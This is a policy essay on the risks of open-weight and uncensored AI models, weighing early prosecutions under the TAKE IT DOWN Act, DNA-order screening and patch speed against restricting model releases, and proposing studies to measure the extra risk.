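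President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It treated them as strategically valuable to the United States because other countries might adopt them as standards, and it left the decision to release weights to developers. The plan still had the government test the most capable models for national security risks.

A year later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia co-wrote an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies signed it at first. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full text, listed more than 270 signatories by August 3.

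The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and to help startups and researchers get computing power.

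Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the attack on its network supports the point about defenders. But the signatories don't say who should answer for a harmful derivative, and several of them could be the ones to answer for it. Hugging Face and Ollama host uncensored models, Venice commissioned one, and Black Forest Labs made the image model behind many deepfake adapters.

### The Take It Down Act in practice

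The clearest American example of a law that targets harmful use is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, it makes publishing certain intimate images a crime and requires platforms to remove them.

For a deepfake of an adult, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant knowingly published it without consent, that it wasn't a matter of public concern, and that the defendant either intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image depicts a minor. The definition of a deepfake covers images made with any software, so prosecutors don't have to identify the model.

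James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act, after pleading guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated images, and had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. His phone had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In announcing the plea, prosecutors didn't say whether any of these were open-weight derivatives.

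Strahler received a 15-year sentence in September, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence also covers cyberstalking and obscene images of children, so it is weak evidence of how severely courts will punish deepfakes alone.

The case also shows how long the harm can continue after police step in. Beck, who reviewed the first prosecutions for the newsletter Court Watch, writes that local police arrested Strahler soon after a victim came forward. A court ordered him to stay away from her, but about three months later her coworkers began receiving the images. Federal agents did not arrest him until June 2025.

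In May 2026 prosecutors charged two more men, who have not been convicted. One allegedly published deepfakes of about 90 women and the other of about 50, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Beck reports that the FBI linked one of them to his account by comparing its profile picture with his driving records. An offender who did not use a photo of himself might be harder to identify.

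The government has also used the Act against websites. In June it seized two domains that carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

The Act's 48-hour removal duty for platforms took effect on May 19, 2026. The next day the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, warned 12 "nudify" websites to comply, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letter (2026), the FTC threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A nudify site could comply by setting up a removal process and still sell its service. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) objects instead that the removal system could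 also reach lawful material.

Existing law already covers some crimes committed with AI. In November 2026 a Florida man received 47 months in prison for a $260,000 cryptocurrency fraud in which he used AI to imitate a popular streamer's voice, according to the Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

Beck concludes that the Act is useful against the most prolific offenders but that its effect on isolated abuse by a classmate or former boyfriend is unclear.

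### Making misuse harder

People who favour policing use also want stronger defences, which work whether or not anyone catches the attacker.

For hacking, that means finding flaws sooner and installing fixes faster. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme to help secure open-source software. But a fix protects only those who install it. If an attacker can turn a published fix into a working attack in one day and users take two weeks to update, those users are exposed for 13 days. Automatic updates can eliminate most of that delay on a phone or browser, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment.

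For biological weapons, the purchase of synthetic DNA is a useful checkpoint. A supplier can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works even if the customer got advice from an uncensored model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people little more help than the internet did, and suggest that measures at later stages like this one may be stronger. Models have improved greatly since then, so the studies are poor evidence about today's risk, but a would-be attacker still needs materials.

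The AI Action Plan called for institutions with federal research funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. That requirement would not cover privately funded buyers, who could look for a less careful supplier, or chemical weapons.

If a platform ignores a deepfake victim's removal request for 48 hours, the victim can report it through a government website, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). A nonprofit called Stop NCII also coordinates removals across platforms. But the Act requires a platform to remove only the reported image and known identical copies, so if someone with an adapter generates a different picture, the victim has to file a new request.

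### Where policing use falls short

Users are usually harder to catch than publishers. Kolina Koltai, who investigates deepfakes for the journalism group Bellingcat, says that without an offender's device or browser history, it is very difficult to learn which service they used. When investigators shut one site down, others take its place, she says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

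Civitai's "Celebrity" models had a few thousand uploaders but millions of downloads. Even allowing for harmless and repeated downloads, users far outnumber uploaders. By July 2026, Beck had found three people charged under the Take It Down Act. If police caught one offender in 200 and everyone caught served the maximum two-year sentence, the average across all offenders would be less than four days in prison.

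Punishment is also a poor response to some offenders. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles deepfake cases, told Michigan Public that most of his cases involve victims and perpetrators aged 14 to 16. Making the tools harder to find may protect victims this young better than prosecuting their classmates.

Action against tools also has legal problems. When Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who condemns the apps, thinks the law is far too broad and violates the First Amendment. A narrower law against models made for sexual deepfakes might be easier to defend.

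Police face a similar problem with organised cybercrime. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign against services that criminals use to spread malware. Police disrupted one service, Bumblebee, in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Uren compares these operations to mowing a lawn because they have to be repeated, but they still slow criminals down and make them trust one another less.

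Some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, are too large for punishment to make up for, and prison may not deter an attacker who expects to die. Criminal law can punish preparation, but the police have to discover it in time, and no company sees what someone asks a model running on their own computer. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should set more cautious capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, where the provider's controls can reduce some of the risk. Their argument covers only models near the frontier, so it doesn't justify similar limits for a small uncensored chatbot.

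The added risk from open models can also grow while the law and the criminals stay the same. When open models were far behind closed ones, they offered attackers little that was new. As they catch up, the difference between what open and closed models offer attackers depends more on safeguards. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely slowed the hacker in Uren's example, so an uncensored model of equal ability would have added little. Such a model would add much more if newer closed models reliably block these requests. Someone who agreed with NTIA in 2024 could therefore support limits on a few highly capable models now, because NTIA based its advice on the evidence at the time.

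### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Police already seize phones and computers in deepfake and hacking cases. They could record whether the suspect used a closed service, an open model as released, or a modified one. If modified models rarely appeared, duties on modifiers would prevent little harm. If the same few adapter files kept appearing, removing them would probably prevent more harm than pursuing each user.

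Researchers could measure the added risk more directly by giving similar groups of beginners the same realistic but harmless task. One group would have a search engine, another a closed model with its safeguards, and another an uncensored derivative. If the group with the derivative did no better than the group with the closed model, there would be little reason to restrict the derivative. Such trials matter most for biological weapons, where waiting for real cases would be reckless. Inspectors could also place test orders with DNA suppliers to see how many notice a dangerous sequence.

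For hacking, it is useful to compare how quickly attackers can exploit the flaw a published fix reveals with how quickly users install the fix. If updates speed up as open models improve, governments may be able to leave even very capable weights alone. The case for delaying or withholding some weights becomes stronger if attacks speed up and updates don't.

Researchers could use Civitai's ban on models of real people to test whether removing models reduces deepfakes. They could compare the number of new deepfakes of people whose adapters largely disappeared with the number for people whose adapters reappeared on Hugging Face. If deepfakes became rarer only for the first group, removing models would be worth the effort even though some copies survive.
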